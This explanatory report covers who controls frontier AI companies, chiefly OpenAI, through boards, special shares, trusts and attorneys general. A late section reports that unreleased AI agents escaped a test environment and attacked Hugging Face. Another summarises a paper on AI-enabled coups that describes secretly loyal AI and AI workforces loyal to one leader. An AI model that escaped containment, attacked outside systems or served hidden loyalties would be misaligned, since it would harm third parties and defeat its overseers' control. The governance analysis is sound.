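# Who controls frontier AI companies: the votes, trusts and vetoes set at their founding

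## What it means to control an AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known outside China. Each is a company or part of one, so company law determines who runs it, through shares, votes, board seats and a founding document that is hard to change. To control such a company is to have the legal power to choose its directors, or to make or block its largest decisions, such as selling the business or releasing a model. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic arranged that power in unusual ways because they did not want ordinary stockholders alone to decide what happened to the technology.

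### What there is to control

Most of the value of an AI company lies in its model weights, training code, computing contracts and key staff. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They fit in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The training code is the software that produces the next model. The computing contracts secure the chips and data centres that everything runs on. The key staff know how to use the other three.

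Whoever gains control of Anthropic gains a claim on computing power that no newcomer could assemble quickly. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, by the journalists Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, based on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably cover different obligations, but both are very large.

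Whoever controls an AI company usually controls its model weights, code, computing power and staff. The weights and code normally belong to the company rather than to the scientists who made them. The company also holds the computing contracts, and its staff take instructions from managers who answer to the chief executive. A new chief executive can sell access to the weights, cancel a safety test or move the computers to another project. Control over the staff is the least secure because they can resign.

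### Shares, votes and the board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows on its cover that the company is a Delaware corporation, as many other large American companies are. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the business or oversees those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the public document that sets the classes of shares and their votes. Stockholders elect the board but do not run the company, and the board hires and fires the chief executive.

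Directors owe the company and its stockholders two duties, loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, though a court will normally step in only over gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. The rule gives directors so much discretion that who they are often matters more than how their duties are worded.

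Tern Labs, an invented company, has 1,000 shares. Its founder, Ana, holds 300, a venture fund holds 550 and the staff hold 150. If someone buys Tern for $1 billion, Ana receives $300 million, the fund $550 million and the staff $150 million. A cash-flow right is a claim like these on profits or sale proceeds. A control right is a legal power to decide or block something, such as electing directors or vetoing a sale, and a person can hold either kind of right without the other.

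By default under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win the seats. So the fund, with 55% of the votes, can fill all five seats on Tern's board. If Ana had insisted at the start on ten votes for each of her shares, she would have 3,000 of the 3,700 votes, or 81%, and could fill all five seats herself, with no change to the payouts. Shares like hers are called supervoting shares. An opinion on the Delaware Courts website uses the same ten-to-one ratio to explain how insiders keep control with less than half the equity. Ana could sell most of her stake and still keep control. If the shares she sells drop to one vote each, she needs only 91 of the 1,000 shares to outvote everyone else, by 910 votes to 909.

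Tern's founder and investors can separate votes from money even further. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a class of shares to carry full votes, limited votes or none, and a charter may also reserve some board seats for one class to fill. (Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, as reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).) Suppose Tern issues one extra share, called a special-class share, to a trust that exists to protect the company's mission. The share has no claim on profits, but its holder elects three of the five directors. Suppose also that the fund, before investing, obtained a protective provision, a clause that requires its consent to any sale. Ana still has 81% of the ordinary votes, but they fill only two seats. She also cannot remove the trust's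 three directors without cause, because the Delaware Code gives that power to the class that elected them.

Who controls Tern now depends on the decision. The trust's three directors can outvote Ana's two on whether to release a model. A sale needs the board's approval, a stockholder vote that Ana can decide, and the fund's consent, so the board, Ana or the fund can block it. To abolish the trust's share, Ana must amend the charter. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires a board resolution, a majority of the outstanding votes and a separate vote of any class whose powers the amendment would harm. The trustees hold the only share in their class, so they can refuse. They lose that protection if the founders gave the charter a termination clause, which lets a large majority of stockholders end the trust's powers.

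### Legal forms that carry a mission

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). PBC status widens what directors may consider but does not by itself change who elects them.

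A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, usually through shares or a special right to choose the company's board. The charity has no stockholders, so no investor can buy it. If it is a Delaware nonstock corporation, the Delaware Code allows its board to amend its certificate of incorporation by majority vote, unless the certificate also requires its members' approval.

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes such a trust valid even though it has no beneficiary to enforce its terms, and allows a person appointed in the trust document to enforce them. If the trust holds shares, the trustees vote them. A purpose trust or charity that holds a company's shares in this way is a mission guardian, meaning a person or body that does not answer to investors and may put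 the company's mission above their returns.

### The right to decide what nobody wrote down

Founders cannot settle everything in advance with rules about which tests must precede a release and which buyers are unacceptable, so they still need guardians. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, separate the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else. Listing every right is costly, so some decisions stay open, and they define ownership as the purchase of the right to make those decisions. When one party gains residual rights, another loses them.

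In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract for coal but cannot foresee every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. The mine's owner may be within his rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. He can also charge heavily for better coal, because hauling it from elsewhere would be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who expects it may build at an equal distance from several mines, at some extra cost. Or she may buy the mine first, which lets her order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the manager, now her employee, has less reason to think up improvements, because she can veto them or take part of the gain.

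An AI company's charter is a contract with the same gaps, in a much less predictable business. The founders of a laboratory in 2015 could not have listed the models its board would have to consider releasing in 2026. A Delaware board has authority over whatever the statute and the charter do not assign elsewhere. This is very nearly a residual right in Hart's sense, so board seats give more control than most promises about the mission.

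Hart's work on prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny is even closer to the problem of protecting a mission. Governments write elaborate contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, education and much else, but they cannot specify the quality of the guards. An operator that keeps whatever it saves therefore has a reason to hire cheap ones. The same argument applied to safety testing favors giving the residual right to someone with no claim on the profits. Hart cautions that removing the stockholders is unlikely to solve the problem fully, because a nonprofit operator can spend the savings on higher salaries. That caution applies to every nonprofit parent.

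Founders part with residual rights because they need money. An investor who holds only a share of future profits has little protection against a founder who overpays herself or clings to her job, so he asks for votes. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, whose model Hart summarises, weigh the investor's need for protection against the founder's private benefits, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision, which she cannot transfer to anyone. An investor in full control might destroy those benefits for profit, and the founder is too poor to pay him not to. Under some assumptions, their solution is for the founder to keep control when profits are healthy and for the investor to take it when they are not. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found much the same arrangement in real venture capital contracts. Investors could gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level,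 and they gave up most of their control rights if the firm did very well.

Founders therefore bargain best before they need large capital. They still have alternatives, like a plant owner who has not yet chosen a site. They can compare investors, reject a bad offer and write the charter first, so that later investors buy in on its terms. Once the company needs billions for its next data centre and only a handful of investors can supply them, those investors can ask for changes that the founders would earlier have refused. The need for money matters more than the company's age. A start-up with no money and only one interested fund has little to bargain with, and Kaplan and Strömberg's evidence suggests that a thriving company can win back control.

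The theory's foundation is disputed. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could write into their contract a game of announcements, challenges and fines that would later make each side report the truth. Ownership would then not matter. Hart knows of no contract that does this and concludes that people are not fully rational. Both sides largely agree that contracts have gaps, but they disagree about why.

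Formal control is also worth less when a company depends on people who can leave. If the mine's manager is indispensable, buying the mine gains the plant owner little, because the manager can demand a huge raise for digging the better coal. In another of Hart's examples, a project costs $100 and will yield $120, but is worth nothing without its manager, who has borrowed the $100. Halfway through, she threatens to leave unless the lender reduces her debt. With equal bargaining power, they split the $120 and her debt falls to $60, so a lender who foresees this won't lend. Researchers could bargain in the same way at an AI laboratory whose whole value lay in their heads. As more of the value moves into weights, code and computing contracts, formal control of the company is worth more.

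### Capture

Capture means that one person or one investor gains the power to direct the company despite the checks its founders set up. A founder can do this with supervoting shares. Ana holds 81% of the votes and no trust can block her, so she can replace any director who objects to her plans. Under the Delaware Code, a court can generally overturn a deal between her and the company unless the deal was fair or disinterested directors or stockholders approved it, but her other decisions don't get this review.

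An investor can take control of a company by buying a majority of the votes. A veto over new share issues may be enough if the company will run out of money without issuing more shares. Guardians who appoint their own successors can also end up in control, because stockholders cannot vote them out. If the guardians come to value their own standing, or their friendship with the chief executive, above the mission, they are still the people best placed to correct the problem.

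A remedy for one kind of capture tends to create a risk of another. Ana's ten-vote shares keep the fund from taking control but leave her unchecked. The trust's share checks Ana, but nothing checks the trustees. A termination clause would give power over the trustees to whoever can gather the required majority, who may well be Ana.

In most industries the victims of capture are the other stockholders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that in AI, one person could end up seizing a state. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order, and AI that surpasses top human experts could replace them. The paper identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A chief executive is well placed to exploit all three. He could demand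 unmonitored use of the best models on grounds of productivity and direct computing power to his own projects. Once AI systems did the research, he would also need few of the employees who might have noticed, and Hart's indispensable manager would lose her bargaining power. The argument assumes AI far more capable than what existed when the paper was written in April 2025, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want such power.

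### Five questions for every arrangement

Tern's charter took a few paragraphs to describe, but real charters run to many pages. Asking five questions about a charter reveals most of what matters in it.

1. Who appoints and removes the directors? At Tern the trustees choose three and Ana chooses two, so one must go on to ask who chooses the trustees. Delaware law also allows some directors more votes than others, which means that a count of seats can mislead.

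2. Who can block? The fund cannot make Tern's board do anything, but it can stop a sale. A golden share works in a similar way: its holder can veto named decisions whatever the other shareholders want.

3. Who can amend? A check is only as durable as the clause behind it. Founders can require a large majority for a given action, and under the Delaware Code it then takes the same large majority to remove that requirement. They can also write in a sunset, a rule that ends a special voting right after a set time or event.

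4. Who can enforce? Someone must have both the standing to sue and a reason to do it. In a PBC, only stockholders above a minimum holding can bring a claim that the directors failed to balance the three interests. The people whom the company affects cannot.

5. What leverage lies outside the documents? Staff can threaten to leave, a supplier can hold back chips, and a government can make its contracts conditional. Knowledge counts as well. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule obliged a company to disclose publicly what its internal models could do, and directors who do not know that a model exists cannot vote on what happens to it.

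## OpenAI's nonprofit parent, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in December 2015 and issued no shares, which protected it against investors. Less than two years later, they wanted far more money than donors were giving, and they nearly gave control to Elon Musk, a co-founder, to get it. The partnership they announced in 2019 sold investors a share of the profits but left control with the charity's board. No investor could buy control of OpenAI, but the board answered only to state attorneys general.

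### A charity with no owners

In June 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed a plan for an AI laboratory to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. According to the journalist Field's summary in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right answer was not obvious. Altman suggested that whoever ran the laboratory probably should not be one of the five. Musk agreed to everything. In October Altman proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI (2024) published the November email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

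The second key and the consent rule are not in the founding documents. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's attorney general, attaches the Delaware certificate of December 8, 2015 and the bylaws of January 4, 2016. Neither mentions the release of dangerous technology. The bylaws also have the president, who is the chief executive, preside over board meetings, which is close to the opposite of the June plan. The board's authority over everything the corporation did covered a dangerous release, but no rule required the staff to ask first, so in Hart's terms the directors had the residual right but no specific one.

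The certificate provides for no stock. It dedicates the charity's property irrevocably to charitable purposes, forbids private gain, and requires any assets left at dissolution to go to another charity or to a government. A buyer can therefore buy only the charity's assets, and the directors decide whether to sell them.

The directors also elect the board each year. The certificate says that the corporation has no members, while the bylaws make the directors its only members, so either way the directors hold all the votes. They set the board's size at between one and seven, and can remove a director with or without cause. Only they can amend the bylaws. Members can act by written consent without a meeting or prior notice, so on a board of seven, four directors could remove another by signing a document. The board also appoints and dismisses the officers, and in November 2023 it dismissed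 Altman as chief executive.

Donors received no votes for their money. In early 2016, according to a longer version of Field's list, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year. PBS reports that Musk had given about $38 million by May 2017. The California form names Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, then OpenAI's president, as the three directors. Musk had one vote, the same as Clark. He sat on the board because its rules allowed him to be chosen, and he had no right to stay.

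Musk could stop giving money, though, and because OpenAI relied on him for most of its cash, this gave him a good deal of power beyond what was in its bylaws. In August 2017 his money manager, Jared Birchall, said he had withheld the usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep withholding it. Musk also backed the lease on OpenAI's San Francisco office, and in 2016 he had objected to having Altman's name on it.

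### Musk's bid for control in 2017

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit entities or help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It held that position for about a year. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, would cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI's 2017 revenue, mostly gifts, was about $33 million.

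Musk, Sutskever and a third co-founder, Greg Brockman, agreed that the next step was a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, counted more than 20 variations on the plan, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

Equity was the easier part of the negotiations. The other founders had first proposed equal shares, perhaps with more for anyone who put in cash. Musk wanted between 50% and 60%, and Zilis described him as "fairly non-negotiable". A table of shareholdings from September gives Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which leaves 15.77% for everyone else. Birchall described it as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal. If he was right, the two had already accepted that Musk would own most of the company. But Altman testified in 2026 that the proposed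 split ignored the work the others had done, as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The two sides were one board seat apart. Sutskever offered Musk three of six seats, with one each for Brockman, Altman and himself. Musk could then have blocked any decision but not made one alone. Musk answered that investors in the first round, which would be overwhelmingly his money, should appoint a majority of four directors, and common stockholders the other three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and told the others he also needed to be chief executive.

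Musk expected his control to be brief. He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His four seats would have made up 25% of a 16-member board, the smallest share he was comfortable with. At the trial, he told jurors that his majority stake was also meant to dilute quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

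Musk's own rules would have left the others with only his word that he would give up his majority. Adding or removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four seats on the seven-member board, any two of his appointees could have blocked every new director. He could have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

Brockman and Sutskever had seen the problem in August. Zilis told Musk that their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. Under it, power had to be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other three founders. Musk found this "very annoying" and suggested that they start a company.

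On September 20, 2017, just before making their final commitment, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but they no longer thought his intentions were enough. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. They expected that as AGI came closer he would choose to keep his control, even if he did not intend to now.

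Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual". They expected that the company could do without them when control mattered most, unlike Hart's indispensable manager.

All of them feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, so they also argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, when another structure would avoid that possibility. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the point earlier. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and wrote that his stated reasons had changed.

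Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

The few people who ran the OpenAI charity were also negotiating its successor. One man failed to take control because two of them changed their minds at the last moment and were willing to lose their largest donor, not because anything in the certificate or bylaws stopped the deal.

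Musk then tried to gain more control of the charity itself. In early October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more seats on its board, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to solicit staff. They never accepted, and by November they were privately considering whether to remove him. In his journal for November 6, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", but he also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

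Much of this record comes from the two sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's lawyers quoted the journal lines that hurt Brockman most, and OpenAI published longer passages chosen to help its own case. OpenAI's claim that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI relies on his opponents' memories. The seat counts are much more reliable because they come from Musk's own email.

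In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two options, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. He had already proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, but the team did not want to work at Tesla. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told the others that they needed to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

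### The capped-profit partnership

Altman's replacement plan kept the charity at the top of the corporate structure. He sent Musk a term sheet in August 2018 and said he did not expect to take any equity. Birchall, who read it for Musk, thought it looked like a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". OpenAI announced the result in March 2019 and called it a "capped-profit" company in *OpenAI LP* (2019).

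OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. Limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits and normally have no say in management. According to Ithildin's *OpenAI LP*, a summary of complaints filed in court, the general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the charity wholly owned. In its own paperwork, OpenAI called the charity itself the general partner. The charity's directors were in charge either way, and OpenAI GP LLC probably shielded the charity from the partnership's debts.

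Investors and employees were the limited partners. An investor could have bought nine-tenths of the profits without gaining a vote on who ran the business, so cash-flow rights were almost completely separate from control rights. This separation mattered because by then the partnership employed most of OpenAI's staff. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, which summarises a court order, adds that the charity had transferred substantially all its intellectual property to the partnership. The charity kept control and a claim on any profits left after the other partners had received theirs.

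OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and any excess went to the charity. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The table compares two investors who each put in $10 million, one with the first-round cap of 100 times and one with a hypothetical later cap of 8 times.

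| Investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor with 100x cap receives | Charity receives from that stake | Investor with 8x cap receives | Charity receives from that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $80 million | $320 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $80 million | $2.92 billion |

First-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so an investor who made 40 times her money would lose nothing to the cap. The charity would collect much from the early stakes only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable businesses in history. Ithildin's summary of the court order puts the partnership's total cap at "north of $250 billion". That figure must cover more than a small first round, since reaching it at 100 times would take $2.5 billion of investment.

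The company could also renegotiate the caps. The same forum post cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of $1 billion would pass $2 billion after four years and $6 billion after ten, so it would take very little from an investor willing to wait.

Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

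The board in March 2019 had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Three were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five were not: Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Zilis. The rule covered directors' stakes in the partnership but not other ties that can sway a vote as much as equity can. For instance, Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and the announcement left unclear whether its stake counted as his. Brockman and Sutskever were also supposed to oversee the chief executive they worked for.

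A purple box at the start of the paperwork warned investors that they could lose everything they put in, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. According to the term sheet, the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so, it could reinvest all its cash, and the directors owed their duties exclusively to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. An investor who later complained that the board had sacrificed returns to the mission would have had a very weak case.

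### Who could check the board

The answer to the first of the five questions did not change between 2015 and 2019. The directors appointed and removed one another, and no share of the partnership carried a vote on those decisions. An investor could still bargain for a seat. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that it was entitled to a place on the charity's board but had not yet taken it up. One seat among nine would have given Microsoft a voice and access to information, but nothing close to control.

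The published terms gave investors no veto over decisions. The main internal check was the conflict-of-interest rule, which let directors without financial stakes refuse a payout that their colleagues wanted. The rule could not stop a decision that all the directors favored, such as releasing a model too early.

The directors could also amend almost everything. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but there were eight by March 2019, so they had presumably changed the limit. The charity's stated purpose also changed. The certificate filed in 2015 gives the purpose as funding AI research and seeking to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Field gives a different text under the same date, in which the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and the corporation seeks merely to "distribute" its technology. This second text, probably from a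 later amendment, is looser about openness but sets a more ambitious mission. Critics of OpenAI have since invoked that mission, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that giving up the nonprofit's control would violate it.

Enforcement was the weakest part of the structure. OpenAI's charity had no stockholders to sue its directors or vote them out, and its investors had agreed that their returns would not take priority. Its beneficiary was humanity as a whole, which had no practical way to sue. In American law the state attorney general represents the public in such cases, which for OpenAI meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated. Both offices took part in negotiating its 2025 recapitalisation, when Delaware's attorney general spoke of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable" (Delaware News, 2025). An attorney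 general's office can challenge a transfer of charitable assets, but it has a whole state's charities to watch and is much less likely to learn that a board has stopped asking hard questions about an AI model.

Funders could also exert pressure that no document recorded. Musk had shown in 2017 how much a donor could demand without extra votes when he supplied most of the money, and the partnership needed far more money than the charity ever had. In December 2018 Altman told Musk about a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Seven months later Microsoft also became an investor, and its Azure cloud service was to be the preferred platform for OpenAI's research.

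## The OpenAI Foundation's special share and the attorneys general's conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its charity's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the charity would have hired staff to fund work in health care, education and science. The charity would have held a minority stake, reportedly worth about $30 billion, with no special right to choose directors. When the restructuring was completed ten months later, the charity instead held a special share, called Class N, that lets it alone appoint the new company's whole board. But nearly everyone who decides how the charity uses that share also sits on the company's board.

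### Why OpenAI dropped the 2024 plan

Altman told staff in May 2025 that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. He wanted to replace the capped-profit partnership with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but that several companies were now competing. His argument gave no reason to remove the charity, and OpenAI ended up removing only the caps.

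Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) credited civic leaders and its talks with the two offices for the decision, and Jennings's office describes it as a result of the officials' "engagement and prompting".

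OpenAI may also have wanted protection from a takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the conversion, cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off an unsolicited bid from Musk. Such rights protect whoever runs the charity, whether or not they put the mission first.

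### What the Class N share controls

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim on profits above the old caps.

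Control comes from the Class N share, not from the 26%. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the board, as Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and the charity signed. While the Foundation holds Class N, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

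1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. change the mission in its charter;
3. sell the company or its material assets;
4. issue more Class N shares;
5. create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some uses of Class B common stock;
6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N.

Most items on the list block ways around the Foundation's right to appoint directors. For example, without the third item, OpenAI Group's board could sell the model weights to a company the Foundation did not control. The fifth item's exception lets OpenAI Group issue Class B shares in acquisitions without asking the Foundation. This exception implies that Class B shares carry some kind of vote on directors, presumably to remove them.

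The list does not include releasing a model, raising money, signing a computing contract or choosing the chief executive. OpenAI Group's board decides those matters, subject to the Foundation's separate powers over safety. Not For Private Gain calls the new arrangement a "significant downgrade" because the charity had managed the 2019 partnership. The charity also lost its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had previously excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology, which left the charity free not to commercialise AGI at all.

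### What investors can do about the board

OpenAI's stockholders other than the Foundation have somewhat more power than Ana had at Tern, where she could not remove the trust's directors without cause. A two-thirds stockholder vote can remove directors of OpenAI Group, according to Not For Private Gain, but the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, so it fills the vacancies.

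OpenAI Group's board has had nine members since July 2026. If investors removed three of them in January 2027, the other six would still be a majority, and the Foundation would name the three successors. The investors could not remove another three until January 2028, and they never fill a seat themselves. The Foundation could replace all nine directors in a day. A removed director who also sat on the Foundation's board, where investors have no vote, would keep that seat and could help choose the successor.

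The votes for a removal would be hard to gather. Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's ordinary shares among those that can vote. If that is right, and each share carries one vote, a removal needed 66.7% of the votes when the deal closed. The investors held 74%, so holders of nine-tenths of their shares had to agree. If the Foundation's shares did not count, a removal needed two-thirds of the investors' 74%, or 49.3% of the company. Microsoft could have blocked a removal in either case, because the other investors held only 47%.

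The Foundation's 26% stake is less than the third it would need to block a removal alone, and it is likely to fall. New share issues reduce it, as do sales of stock to pay for grants. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI risks, which is equal to 5% of the company at the closing valuation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the Foundation had $167 billion by December 2026, but spending it would reduce the Foundation's share of the votes.

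Investors who cannot appoint directors can still remove them, and a director who expects to be removed for delaying a profitable product may be less willing to delay it. Not For Private Gain argues that any removal right weakens the Foundation for this reason. The annual limit on removals keeps that pressure fairly small.

### Who decides on safety

OpenAI Group's charter suspends a PBC's usual balancing of interests on safety and security matters. When deciding those matters, directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. For example, the board may consider profit when it prices a subscription, but not when it discusses whether the model behind that subscription could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

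Many decisions are harder to classify, such as how much to spend on monitoring models during training. Bracy and Aguilar note that the charter does not define "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. The mission also leaves room for disagreement. In his May 2025 letter, Altman described putting AI tools in everyone's hands as a way to fulfil it, so a director who wants an early release can appeal to the mission without mentioning profit.

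Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The full scope of the committee's authority depends partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

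The best evidence so far that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It is unclear from the testimony which models were involved or how serious the risks were.

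Two months later OpenAI disclosed that models it had not yet released had attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. AI agents had escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

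A power to halt releases could not have prevented this. The committee's authority also covers model development, so it could have demanded better containment, but only if someone had told it about the problem. It is not public whether anyone did. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, which would leave the work to part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with the committee's formal powers.

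### One group of directors on two boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together. But it also left the directors supervising themselves, since seven of the eight people who could dismiss OpenAI Group's board for a bad decision would have taken part in that decision.

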